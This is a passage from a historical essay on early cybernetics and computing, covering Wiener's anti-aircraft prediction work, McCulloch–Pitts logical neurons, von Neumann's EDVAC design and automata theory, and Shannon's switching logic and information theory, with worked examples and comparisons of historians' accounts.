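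Mindell finds several reasons for this result in the method itself. The mathematics assumed a very long record of the past, but a gun crew might track an aircraft for only a few seconds. Starting and stopping the record abruptly also added noise. Squared error was also a poor measure of success for a gun. By that measure, a miss of 500 metres is a hundred times worse than a miss of 50, though neither shell does any damage. A filter designed to minimise squared error may therefore give up some hits to avoid a few enormous misses.

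By November 1942 Bigelow had concluded that the method had no practical use in gunnery at that time, and he doubted that Wiener could bring himself to say so. Malapi-Nelson writes that the two men agreed not to recommend their machine. Mindell, relying on minutes and letters, writes that the committee ended the contract in January 1943, while Wiener was still arguing that two flights were too few and that he should try ten or a hundred. Wiener had a good statistical point, but a larger test would not have shortened the shells' flight time.

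Mindell still finds the decision odd, since Wiener's two contracts had cost only a little over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of the committee's spending on gun control. He suggests that Wiener may not have fitted in, but has no documents to prove it. Weaver did lose patience when Wiener and Bigelow set off on a tour of military bases without an itinerary or permission, and wrote that the matter belonged under "innocents abroad". The committee also declined to pay for ENIAC, so Wiener's ideas were not the only ones it found too remote from the war.

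### A gunner and a patient

By this time Wiener was interested in the people as well as the aircraft. An operator who follows a target through a telescope sees an error, turns a wheel to reduce it and looks again, which is a feedback loop. Bigelow built an apparatus to study this. In Malapi-Nelson's description, a white spot of light moved around the walls of a room, jumping at the corners, while a volunteer tried to keep a red spot on it with a control stick that responded late.

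A badly adjusted controller swings back and forth past its target. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness makes people do the same when they try something simple, such as picking up a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that doctors called this purpose tremor and often found it in patients with injuries to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Patients can also have too little feedback. Syphilis of the spinal cord can destroy the sense of where one's limbs are, and a person who cannot feel or see an arm cannot guide it to the pencil.

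Wiener later called purpose tremor "a most significant confirmation" of his hypothesis about voluntary movement. It was a good result because he and Bigelow had described the illness before they knew it existed. But many faults can make a system swing, and nobody had yet measured the delay or the strength of the correction in a patient, so the resemblance was something for physiologists to test.

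### Purpose without a mind

The three men published their ideas in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short essay in a philosophy journal. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, considers it central to the foundation of the field. The essay defines behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. It ignores what is inside the object and looks only at how the object and its surroundings affect each other. It then classifies behaviour by a series of questions.

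| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active | Passive, like a thrown object |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful | Random, like a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Feedback, as in a torpedo that seeks its target | No feedback, as when a snake strikes at a frog |
| Does it allow for where the goal will be? | Predictive, like a cat chasing a mouse | Not predictive, like an amoeba following a source |

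"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes a snake's strike as purposeful behavior without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct. It says a clock has no purpose of its own, because its hands move in an orderly way but not towards any final position. The paper also divides prediction into orders. A cat chasing a mouse predicts one path, the mouse's. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict two, the target's and the stone's, and an anti-aircraft gunner has the same task. The paper suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in being able to make higher-order predictions.

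Scientists distrusted "teleology", the explanation of things by their purposes, because it seemed to require the future to cause the past. The 1943 essay avoids this problem by using "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A torpedo turns towards a ship because of the present difference between its course and the direction to the ship. The same kind of explanation works for a person lifting a glass of water.

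Rosenblueth and colleagues found no difference in kind that would require scientists to study the behaviour of animals and machines by separate methods. But they did see differences in structure. They contrasted the proteins of living things with the metal parts of machines, and the millions of light-sensitive cells in the eye with the single scanning point of a television. They expected an animal-like robot built with the technology of 1943 to have "quite rudimentary" learning and memory.

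### Does a crooked roulette wheel have a purpose?

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that these definitions cover far too much. He pointed out that an object standing still would show "behaviour" if the things around it moved. The definition of purpose was also too broad, because it required only that one could interpret an action as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. Najafi and Galison recount his examples: a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by, and a roulette wheel to which somebody adds lead so that it favours certain numbers. Each case ends in a definite relation between two things, but hardly anyone would say that the clock, the brick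 or the wheel had a purpose.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little in their earlier essay to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". They accepted that the crooked wheel was purposeful, but replied that it was passive, whereas a guided missile is active. They also insisted that, as objects of scientific study, humans are no different from machines.

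The distinction between active and passive rules out the brick and the wheel, but not the clock, which runs on its own stored energy and so counts as active. The clock differs from the missile because it lacks feedback. A homing missile pushed off course turns back towards its target, but a clock due to stop at midnight has nothing to correct it if it is disturbed. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" would have made a stronger case if it had included feedback in the definition of purpose, rather than using it to mark off one kind of purposeful behaviour.

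Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without implicitly relying on human purposes, and feedback does not answer this doubt. An observer can discover a thermostat's setting by opening windows and seeing which temperature returns, so in this limited sense the goal is a fact about the machine. But the thermostat is set to 20 degrees because a person wanted the room at that temperature. The 1943 essay explains how a machine can pursue a goal, but leaves open what it means to have a goal of one's own.

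### What the book claimed

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener extended these ideas from single movements to the whole nervous system. He argued that some of its most characteristic activities run in circles, with signals going out through the muscles and coming back in through the senses. Physiologists usually described only the path from the senses to the muscles. Wiener also compared nerve cells with the switches in a computer, because a cell either fires or does not, just as a binary digit is either 1 or 0. In this comparison, the problem of memory in animals paralleled that of building memories for machines.

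Wiener reported one numerical test. In 1946 he and Rosenblueth attached a cat's thigh muscle to a lever and loaded it until a tap made it contract rhythmically. They measured how single pulses travelled through the parts of the nerve and muscle loop, and calculated the rhythm using methods engineers had developed for unstable control systems. The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly lay between 12 and 17. Wiener called this agreement "excellent", which seems generous for such a wide range. He also wrote that they were repeating the work and that the new results might refute it.

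Other claims had less support. Warren McCulloch designed a device to help blind people read by turning print into sound, and it had to recognise letters of any size. An anatomist who saw the diagram asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the brain's visual cortex. McCulloch and Walter Pitts then developed a theory that the cortex scans an image at a range of sizes about ten times a second, roughly the frequency of a known brain wave. The similar diagrams and frequencies were suggestive but weak evidence that the cortex works this way.

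The book also covers a measure of information, artificial limbs that might restore some feeling, and the automatic factory. Up to then, computers had taken in numbers and printed out numbers. Wiener pointed out that a computer could instead take input from thermometers and photoelectric cells and send output to motors, serving as a factory's central nervous system. He thought that assembly lines without workers needed only the kind of engineering effort that had gone into radar during the war, on which Galison says the United States spent $2 billion. In the preface to the 1961 edition, Wiener wrote more modestly that the first edition had "barely forecast" the automata that followed.

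Wiener was more cautious about applying cybernetics to society. When the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to use it on the social and economic troubles of the time, he declined because his methods needed long records made under steady conditions. The arrival of the car changed the rubber trade, for example, so figures from before and after it do not describe the same process.

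### Was the enemy pilot the model?

In his 1948 account, Wiener presented a general theory of feedback as a natural result of his anti-aircraft work. Galison thinks the war also shaped how the theory describes people. In his view, the Allies imagined their enemies in several ways. Propaganda presented the Japanese as less than human, and to a bomber crew the inhabitants of a distant city were anonymous. Wiener, by contrast, faced a skilled, calculating opponent whom nobody could question or even see. He had only the aircraft's motion to work from, and his forecast was the same whether a swerve came from the pilot, the machine or a gust of wind. Wiener therefore treated pilot and aircraft as a single "black box", known only by its inputs and outputs.

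Galison argues that Wiener next applied this picture to the Allied gunner, who was also part of the system, and then to human beings in general. He cites a 1944 exchange in which the psychologist Edwin Boring gave Wiener a list of fourteen mental abilities to reduce to inputs, outputs and circuits. Galison does not claim that cybernetics could only have begun this way. The project's reports give his account some support. In one, which Malapi-Nelson quotes, "the pilot behaves like a servo-mechanism", a machine that uses feedback to follow a command.

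Malapi-Nelson disagrees with Galison about what Bigelow's spots of light represented. For Galison, the volunteer with the control stick stood for a pilot struggling with an aircraft that responded late. Malapi-Nelson prefers to read the white spot as the enemy aircraft and the volunteer as the gunner, based on records from 1941 in which Bigelow explained the apparatus himself. If that reading is right, Wiener was studying the reactions of someone on his own side, who could have answered questions.

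Mindell also thinks that Wiener and the historians who followed him, including Galison, pay too little attention to other engineers. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer on the committee, wrote that researchers should study "the human being as a servo". According to Mindell, Wiener first mentioned the idea about a year later. In May 1942 E. B. Ferrell of Bell Telephone Laboratories analysed an operator's eye, brain and muscles as parts of a feedback circuit with the gun controls. Wiener claimed credit for bringing the theory of control machinery into communication engineering, but Bode and others had published on feedback before him, and he hardly ever cited them.

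Mindell has the better evidence on where the idea came from. Hazen and Ferrell wanted a steadier gunner, and they could treat a person as part of a machine without imagining an enemy. Rosenblueth had also worked with Walter Cannon, whose 1932 book described how the body keeps itself stable. Galison is more persuasive about why Wiener insisted on judging minds only from the outside. Wiener had to judge an enemy pilot that way, and the 1943 essay made it a general rule. Secrecy helps explain why the public came to see the ideas as Wiener's. His contract ended in January 1943, which left him free to publish, while engineers with similar ideas could say nothing until at least 1945.

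## Why did von Neumann describe a computer as neurons?

Wiener compared nerve cells with computer switches in a 1948 book, but von Neumann had already made the comparison in his EDVAC report of June 1945, a design document for the Army. The report describes the computer as having "organs" and a "memory", and it explains the circuits with idealised nerve cells instead of vacuum tubes. Von Neumann took those cells from a paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts.

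### A nerve cell as a logical switch

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, set out to describe the nervous system in the language of logic. They made five assumptions about nerve cells, or neurons:

1. A neuron either fires or does not fire.
2. It fires when a fixed number of its inputs are active at almost the same moment. This number is its threshold.
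3. The only delay that matters occurs at the synapse, the junction between one neuron and the next.
4. A single active inhibitory input prevents the neuron from firing.
5. The connections never change.

The delay at a synapse is a little over half a millisecond, so one can treat time in the network as a series of equal steps. A McCulloch–Pitts neuron fires if, at the previous step, enough of its ordinary (excitatory) inputs were active and none of its inhibitory inputs were. Such neurons can carry out simple logic with two inputs, A and B.

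| Operation | Threshold | Connections | Fires one step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | A and B both excite it | at least one of them fires |
| A AND B | 2 | A and B both excite it | both fire together |
| A AND NOT B | 1 | A excites it, B inhibits it | A fires without B |

NOT by itself is harder to build. A neuron for "NOT B" would have to fire whenever B does not, but no neuron in this scheme fires without a stimulus. The solution is to add a neuron that fires at every step. If this neuron excites the output neuron and B inhibits the output neuron, the output is NOT B. The added neuron can be one that excites itself, since a single pulse then keeps it firing forever, but this puts a loop in the network.

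### What McCulloch and Pitts proved

In a network without loops, every pulse passes through and is gone. McCulloch and Pitts proved that the firing of any neuron in such a network matches a logical statement about which inputs fired and how many steps ago. They also proved that one can build a network for any such statement, though its answer may come a few steps late. The only condition, which is also what makes NOT difficult, is that the statement must be false when all the inputs are silent.

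Their example was an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, but one that stays there feels cold. Their network has one receptor for warmth and one for cold, and its two output neurons follow these rules:

heat felt at *t* = warmth at *t* − 1, or (cold at *t* − 3 and no cold at *t* − 2)

cold felt at *t* = cold at *t* − 2 and cold at *t* − 1

If the cold receptor fires only at step 1, the heat neuron fires at step 4. If it fires at steps 1 and 2, the cold neuron fires at step 3, but the heat neuron also fires at step 5, so the network produces a flash of heat after a longer contact ends. McCulloch and Pitts had written that a longer contact causes only a feeling of cold. Adding "and no cold at *t* − 4" to the first rule would correct the error, and the theorem guarantees that a network for the corrected rule exists.

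Loops make the mathematics much harder, because a pulse can circulate indefinitely. A neuron may then fire because of something that happened at an unknown time in the past. McCulloch and Pitts gave a method for working out what such a network does, though they admitted that, for lack of space, they had presented part of the argument "very sketchily". They added, without writing out a proof, that a network equipped with a tape, and the means to read and change it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without the tape, a network with loops can compute only some of them. A network of ten neurons, for instance, has only 1,024 patterns of firing, so it cannot keep a count that goes higher. *Conjoined Twins*, in *Communications of the ACM*, says that McCulloch and Pitts considered neurons equivalent to Turing machines, but it doesn't mention that the network needs a tape.

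A colleague who helped draw the figures for the 1943 paper recalled in a memoir, *Warren and Walter*, that neither McCulloch nor Pitts knew of Turing's work at the time. But McCulloch said in 1948 that he had made no real progress until he saw Turing's work. The memoir must be mistaken, since the paper mentions the Turing machine by name.

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that connections never change, but argued that their model could still represent learning, because for any network whose connections change, there is a fixed network with loops that behaves in the same way. They did not think the brain learned this way, and warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Learning can survive sleep, anaesthesia and coma, so they took it to be a lasting change in the nerves.

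McCulloch and Pitts were less careful about the mind, writing that in psychology "the fundamental relations are those of two-valued logic". Their theorems do not establish this, because it would follow only if real neurons were simple switches and nothing else in the brain mattered. McCulloch had come to the subject from philosophy and psychology, wondering how something like mathematics could arise. Kay, in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, argues that his work with Pitts led the way in making the mind, as distinct from the brain and behaviour, a subject for natural science again.

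### The five parts of the machine

In the EDVAC report, von Neumann divided the computer into parts by function, then compared those parts with a nervous system.

| Part | Job | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Central arithmetic | Adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides | Associative neurons |
| Central control | Carries out the instructions in the proper order | Associative neurons |
| Memory | Holds instructions, tables and intermediate results | Associative neurons |
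| Input | Brings material in from cards or tape | Sensory neurons |
| Output | Sends results out to cards or tape | Motor neurons |

Associative neurons are the ones that connect the senses to the muscles. Von Neumann asked why the machine needed a memory of its own, since cards and tape also store information and existing machines used them for almost everything. His answer was that a very fast computer would be of limited use if it had to wait for cards. He also found it "tempting" to treat the whole memory as one organ, with parts that could hold instructions or numbers as needed, which is the stored-program idea.

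Von Neumann next considered what to build these parts from. A digital machine needs elements with two or more stable states. An element that receives a stimulus must be able to send out several of the same strength, so it has to draw its energy from a source other than the stimulus. Telegraph relays and vacuum tubes meet these requirements, and he observed that neurons do too. He adopted McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron and left out the finer details of how nerves behave. A relay took about ten milliseconds to respond and a neuron about one, while a vacuum tube could respond in a thousandth of a millisecond.

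Because tubes were so fast, von Neumann decided that EDVAC should do one thing at a time and use as few tubes as possible. Multiplying two numbers of 27 binary digits means pairing each digit of one with each digit of the other, which makes 729 pairs. Combining the results brings the total to between 1,000 and 1,500 steps. Even at ten milliseconds per step, relays would need at least 10 to 15 seconds, so designers of relay machines had them do many steps at once, which required more equipment. With tubes, the same multiplication takes 1 to 1.5 milliseconds.

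To design the circuits, von Neumann replaced the tube with an imaginary element, drawn as a circle, with excitatory and inhibitory inputs, a threshold and a delay of one step. He presented this as a temporary simplification, and engineers would have to deal with the real electrical behaviour of tubes later.

### Adding 1 + 1 + 1

An adder shows why the simplification was useful. To add two binary numbers, a machine works one column at a time, from the right. Each column contains up to three digits, one from each number and one carried from the column before. The total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which in binary is 00, 01, 10 or 11. The right-hand digit is the result for that column, and the left-hand digit is the new carry.

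Thresholds make it easy to count the 1s. Connect all three inputs to each of three neurons, ANY, TWO and ALL, with thresholds of 1, 2 and 3. TWO fires when at least two inputs are active, so it gives the carry. The result digit should be 1 when exactly one input is active or when all three are:

result = (ANY and not TWO) or ALL

| Sum | ANY | TWO (carry) | ALL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
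| 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 + 1 + 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For 1 + 1 + 1, the three inputs are active at step 0, and ANY, TWO and ALL fire at step 1. A fourth neuron, which ANY excites and TWO inhibits, does not fire at step 2. A fifth neuron delays the pulse from ALL by one step so that it does not arrive too early. A sixth neuron, an OR, receives that pulse at step 3, and the result digit is 1. With the carry of 1, the answer is binary 11, or three.

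The carry comes out after one step. If the digits of the next column arrive at that moment, TWO can send its pulse straight back to the inputs, and the same six neurons will add numbers of any length. The loop acts as a memory for one digit. An engineer can check this on paper before deciding whether to build the six elements from tubes or relays.

### A theory of the brain or a way to draw circuits?

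Much of the EDVAC report suggests that the neurons were a convenient notation. In an introduction to a reprint of the report, the historian William Aspray explains that the neurons let von Neumann show what each part of the computer had to do without choosing its components. The staff at the University of Pennsylvania had begun thinking about storing instructions at least eight months before von Neumann joined them, and he discussed the ideas in the report with them at length. By Aspray's account, only the description of these ideas "stripped of all engineering details" was von Neumann's alone.

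The design also follows vacuum tubes wherever they differ from nerves. Von Neumann thought the nervous system probably had no central clock, but he recommended one for EDVAC. He had the machine do one operation at a time, though a brain does many at once. He used the word "intelligent" only for people. Operators had to give the machine instructions in "absolutely exhaustive detail", after which it would need no further intelligent help from them unless it broke down.

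The comparison still goes further than an engineer would need, since thinking of a card reader as a sensory nerve doesn't help anyone design a better one. While writing the report, von Neumann was talking with a group that hoped to found a Teleological Society to study organisms and machines together. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, takes this as a sign that people in his circle saw the modern computer as a thinking machine, but adds that von Neumann avoided calling computers brains. He kept some of the biological vocabulary after he stopped describing computers as neurons. In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann still listed the "main organs" of their Princeton computer, including one for memory.

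In the circuit descriptions, von Neumann's neurons are better understood as notation, because the adder would work just as well if McCulloch and Pitts had been completely wrong about the brain. He did think that neurons were enough like switches to be worth comparing with them, but this belief about nerves did not commit him to thinking that EDVAC would be intelligent. He spent much of his remaining life investigating how far the comparison held.

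### "Playing with a fire hose"

Von Neumann was soon discouraged. In a letter to Wiener of 29 November 1946, quoted by Lamm in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, he compared neurology to studying ENIAC with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and "no methods of intervention more delicate than playing with a fire hose". He proposed to start with viruses, which are much simpler than a brain and smaller than a cell, but still reproduce.

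The theorems of 1943 did not help with this problem because they were so general. A network exists for almost any behaviour, so a brain's behaviour reveals little about its wiring. McCulloch agreed, and said in 1948 that only a wiring diagram could show how a nervous system carried out a particular operation. He complained that as a psychiatrist he had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine" without a blueprint, a position much like Wiener's with the enemy pilot.

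In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann explained his difficulties to a meeting of brain researchers in Pasadena in September 1948. He used "automata" to mean both computers and living things. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) placed the new field on the borders of mathematical logic, computer engineering and the study of nerves.

Von Neumann called the theorems of McCulloch and Pitts probably the most significant result so far. In his version, a finite network can do anything that one can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because one can easily describe a device that tells whether two trains of pulses, however long, contain the same number of pulses, but a finite network without a tape will run out of states to count with. His main point holds without the literal claim. People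 who said that some clearly described mental ability was beyond any mechanism now had to explain why a network could not do it.

But a complete description may be impossible to write in practice. Von Neumann took the example of recognising a triangle. Straight-sided triangles are easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or with only shading to mark the inside, and the list becomes vaguer as it grows. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of the general ability to see that two shapes are alike. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. In that case, logic could not explain the brain in simpler terms. He told the meeting that a network built from a full verbal list of what the brain does might be too large to fit into the universe.

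The anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó objected that he could remember the lecture but the McCulloch–Pitts automaton could not. Von Neumann replied that one can make a memory out of switches, but that there were strong signs nature does not do so.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A second difficulty was that parts fail. Von Neumann estimated that a fast computer might carry out 10¹² operations on one problem, and that a single mistake could ruin the result. Engineers considered a telephone relay excellent if it failed once in 10⁹ operations, but at that rate the computer would still make about a thousand mistakes. People live for decades even though their neurons sometimes fail. Designers made their machines stop at the first error so that somebody could find and repair the fault, whereas organisms keep going and deal with it later.

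In the discussion he showed what simple repetition could achieve. Suppose a machine makes one error in 10¹⁰ operations, or about a hundred in the whole problem. Run three of these machines side by side, compare them after every operation, and continue with the answer that at least two of them give. The majority can be wrong only if two machines fail on the same operation. For any one pair the chance of this is 10⁻²⁰, and there are three pairs, so over the whole problem it is

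10¹² × 3 × 10⁻²⁰ = 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one in 33 million. The calculation assumes that the machines fail independently and that whatever compares them never fails.

Von Neumann removed the second assumption in lectures on unreliable components in 1952, where the device that takes the vote can also make mistakes. If each of three signals is wrong with probability *p*, and the voting device errs with probability *e*, its output is wrong with probability

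*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

If *e* is 1 per cent and *p* is 5 per cent, one round of voting reduces the error to about 1.7 per cent and a second reduces it to 1.1 per cent, after which it stays just above 1 per cent. Errors still occur, but they no longer accumulate. This works only if *e* is less than one-sixth. With worse components, repeated voting moves the error rate towards 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. The method also requires much more equipment, since every signal needs several copies.

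Weiss, a researcher at the 1948 meeting, doubted that such methods could explain the brain, which recovers from injuries that nobody could have planned for. Von Neumann answered that a designer need not foresee each accident. Armour plate, for example, resists any shell up to a certain force, including shells from guns that do not exist yet. This is a good answer for disturbances below some limit, but it is less convincing for Weiss's case, in which the paths between nerves have changed and the animal still behaves normally. According to McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues in *Neurophysiology*, von Neumann himself later told American psychiatrists that the known explanations of stability, such as thresholds, feedback and redundancy, were useful but inadequate.

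### A machine that builds itself

The interest in viruses led von Neumann to ask whether a machine could copy itself. Such a machine seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. One would also expect any machine to be more complicated than what it makes.

In the Pasadena lecture, von Neumann avoided both problems with three devices. They float in a reservoir with plenty of loose parts, of about a dozen kinds.

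- A builds any machine when somebody gives it the description.
- B copies any description.
- C makes A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and sets it free.

When the combination A + B + C receives a description of A + B + C, it builds a second A + B + C and inserts a copy of the description into it. The offspring is therefore identical to the parent and can reproduce in turn. B copies the description without interpreting it, so the description does not have to describe itself.

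Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and the copying to the way cells duplicate their genetic material. A random change in the description resembles a mutation and would usually be fatal. But the description can also include a machine, F, that plays no part in reproduction. A change in the part describing F alters F, and the offspring inherit the alteration and still reproduce.

He gave this lecture five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Lamm notes that cells do treat DNA in both of these ways, but calls the scheme a "how-possibly model". It proves that a machine can reproduce without contradiction, but biologists still had to find out how organisms do it. Von Neumann himself thought that a real gene probably held only general cues. He also suggested that machines below some level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those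 above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves. He had no exact measure of complication, so this remained a conjecture. Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after his death, replaces the floating parts with a grid of identical cells, each with 29 possible states.

### The last comparison

Von Neumann was dying of cancer when he prepared lectures for Yale University, which published the unfinished text in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*. The essay *Von Neumann on the brain* collects the book's main estimates.

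| | Neurons | Vacuum tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one brain or computer | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ |
| Time for one response | 5 milliseconds | 0.001 milliseconds |
| Energy for one response | 0.001 erg | 100 ergs |

A tube is thus 5,000 times as fast as a neuron, but a brain has a million times as many elements. If every element worked at full speed, the brain would produce 2 × 10¹² responses a second, 200 times the computer's 10¹⁰. It gets this advantage only by doing many things at once, which von Neumann had decided against for EDVAC. In 1948 he had traced the tube's bulk to the depth of the space in which it controls its current. That space is about a millimetre deep, while a neuron's membrane is about a thousandth as thick, and a thousandfold difference in length makes a billionfold difference in volume.

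Brains and computers differ more sharply in precision. Von Neumann put the precision of a nerve circuit at about 1 per cent, and he had explained in 1948 why that would be far too low for a computer. Rounding errors are roughly random, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 million multiplications, it is about 10,000 times the error of a single step, so a final answer good to 10 per cent needs steps accurate to at least one part in 100,000. Steps accurate to 1 per cent would reach an error of 10 per cent after only a hundred steps. A brain therefore cannot be carrying out long chains of arithmetic as EDVAC did.

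Nerves also represent numbers differently from digital computers. A nerve that signals pressure may send 125 pulses a second when the pressure is high and 71 when it is lower. This is inefficient, since counting to a million takes a million pulses, while a binary number needs only about 20 digits. But losing one pulse hardly changes the number, whereas one wrong binary digit can change it greatly. Each pulse is all-or-none, like a digit, but the pulse rate varies smoothly, like a quantity in an analogue machine.

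Readers of the book disagree about how much weight von Neumann gave to the analogue side. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who introduced the second edition, conclude that the brain is a parallel analogue machine. *Von Neumann on the brain* objects that this is more their opinion than his, quoting his statement that the nervous system has "a prima facie digital character". Communications of the ACM interprets the book as saying that neurons work in both digital and analogue ways, and so are not truly equivalent to switches. The 1948 lecture supports this last reading. In it, von Neumann described the control of blood pressure as a loop that is digital in the nerves and analogue in the blood, but said he would ignore the analogue part to keep the discussion simple. Ten years later, the estimate of 1 per cent precision had made it impossible to treat the brain as a slower EDVAC.

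## What did Shannon think machines could do?

Claude Shannon worked on telephone switching before he turned to thinking machines, and he expected such machines to do a great deal. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) listed machines he believed possible "in the immediate future", including ones that would translate languages, orchestrate a melody, make strategic decisions in simplified military operations and carry out logical deductions. His best-known work, a theory of communication, nevertheless does not deal with the meaning of messages.

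### Switches that follow logic

*Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987) describes how Shannon, while finishing his degree at the University of Michigan, saw a card on the wall advertising a job running Bush's differential analyser at MIT. A complicated circuit of relays controlled the analyser. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes, so one circuit can operate the switches of another. Shannon had taken a course in symbolic logic at Michigan, and he realised that relay circuits obey Boolean algebra, in which every quantity is either 0 or 1. This idea became his 1937 master's thesis.

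If two switches are wired in series, current flows only when both are closed, which is the logical AND. If they are wired in parallel, current flows when at least one is closed, which is OR. A contact that opens when its relay switches on gives NOT. A designer can therefore write a circuit as a formula and simplify the formula before wiring anything.

Suppose a lamp should light when A and B are on, when C is on and B is off, or when A and C are on. With AB for "A and B", + for "or" and B′ for "not B", the direct design has three branches of two contacts each:

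AB + B′C + AC

Since B is always either on or off, AC is the same as ABC + AB′C. But ABC can be true only when AB already is, and AB′C only when B′C is. The third branch never lights the lamp by itself, so the designer can leave it out:

AB + B′C + AC = AB + B′C

The circuit now needs four contacts instead of six. Liversidge quotes Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, who called the insight "monumental" because it let engineers check a design with mathematics instead of trial and error. McCulloch and Pitts applied the same kind of logic to nerve cells six years later, but Shannon's circuits didn't depend on a theory of the brain.

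### Measuring information

Shannon worked on secret codes at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the war, and one of his theorems underlay the scrambled telephone that Churchill used to speak to Roosevelt. He then turned to communication in general, and in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) he defined the problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. A source selects the message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, a channel carries the signal and may add noise, and a receiver reconstructs the message for its destination.

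Messages usually mean something, but Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Engineers have to build a system before anyone knows which messages will go through it, so it must work for any message, including nonsense. Liversidge compares the engineer to a truck driver carrying sealed packing cases.

The amount of information therefore depends on what the source could have sent. Adding one relay to a group doubles the number of states the group can be in, and it seems natural to say that this adds one unit of storage. A logarithm to base 2 increases by one with each doubling, and Ralph Hartley had proposed a logarithmic measure in 1928. Shannon called the unit a bit, short for binary digit, a word the statistician John Tukey had suggested. A choice among 32 equally likely symbols, as on a teleprinter, carries 5 bits.

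Most sources are not so even-handed. For unequal probabilities *p*, Shannon defined the entropy of the source as

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Take a source with four messages:

| Message | Probability | Code | Average digits contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 0.375 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 0.375 |

The entropy is ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ⅛ · 3 + ⅛ · 3 = 1.75 bits, and the code in the table uses exactly 1.75 digits per message on average. A code that gave every message two digits would waste an eighth of the line's capacity. No code can average fewer digits per message than the entropy. Entropy is highest when all the messages are equally likely (2 bits here) and zero when the receiver already knows which message is coming. Telegraphers had long used the same method by giving E, the most common letter, the shortest symbol.

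A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry per unit of time. If *N*(*T*) is the number of different signals that fit into a time *T*, the capacity is the value that log₂ *N*(*T*) ÷ *T* approaches as *T* grows. A teleprinter sending six symbols a second has a capacity of 30 bits a second. The calculation is harder for a telegraph because its symbols differ in length. Shannon found its capacity to be 0.539 bits per unit of time, where a dot with its gap takes two units. A channel with a capacity of 7 bits a second can carry four messages a second from the source in the table, but only three and a half with the two-digit code.

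Shannon proved, surprisingly, that making errors rarer on a noisy channel does not require sending messages ever more slowly. Suppose a channel reverses one binary digit in a hundred, at random. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote, much as von Neumann later did with unreliable components, reduces the errors to about 3 in 10,000, but it uses two-thirds of the channel for repetition. Shannon showed that longer codes can do better. This channel has a capacity of about 0.92 bits per digit, and at any rate below that, a long enough code can make errors as rare as anyone likes. He proved that such codes exist but did not supply practical ones, and engineers needed decades to find good ones.

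### Wiener's opposite sign

Wiener published his own measure of information in 1948, in *Cybernetics*. He thought of information as a degree of order. Because entropy in physics measures disorder, he defined information as negative entropy. His formula is in effect Shannon's without the minus sign.

For the four messages in the table, Wiener's expression rises from −1.75 before the message arrives to 0 afterwards, when one message is certain, a gain of 1.75 bits. Shannon's entropy falls from 1.75 to 0, so the receiver has lost 1.75 bits of uncertainty. That October, Shannon wrote to Wiener that the difference was partly a "mathematical pun" and that they would get the same answer to any particular question.

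Neither Wiener nor Shannon was clearly the first to find the formula. Wiener wrote that the idea had occurred to several people at about the same time, and named Shannon, the statistician Ronald Fisher and himself. Shannon credited Wiener's wartime report on prediction with the first clear treatment of communication as a statistical problem. But Shannon alone developed the idea of channel capacity and the theorem about noise, partly because he and Wiener worked on different problems. Wiener was trying to predict the path of an enemy aircraft, and had no control over how the pilot flew. On a telephone line, the sender and receiver can cooperate, so it made sense for Shannon to look for the best code.

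### Guessing the next letter

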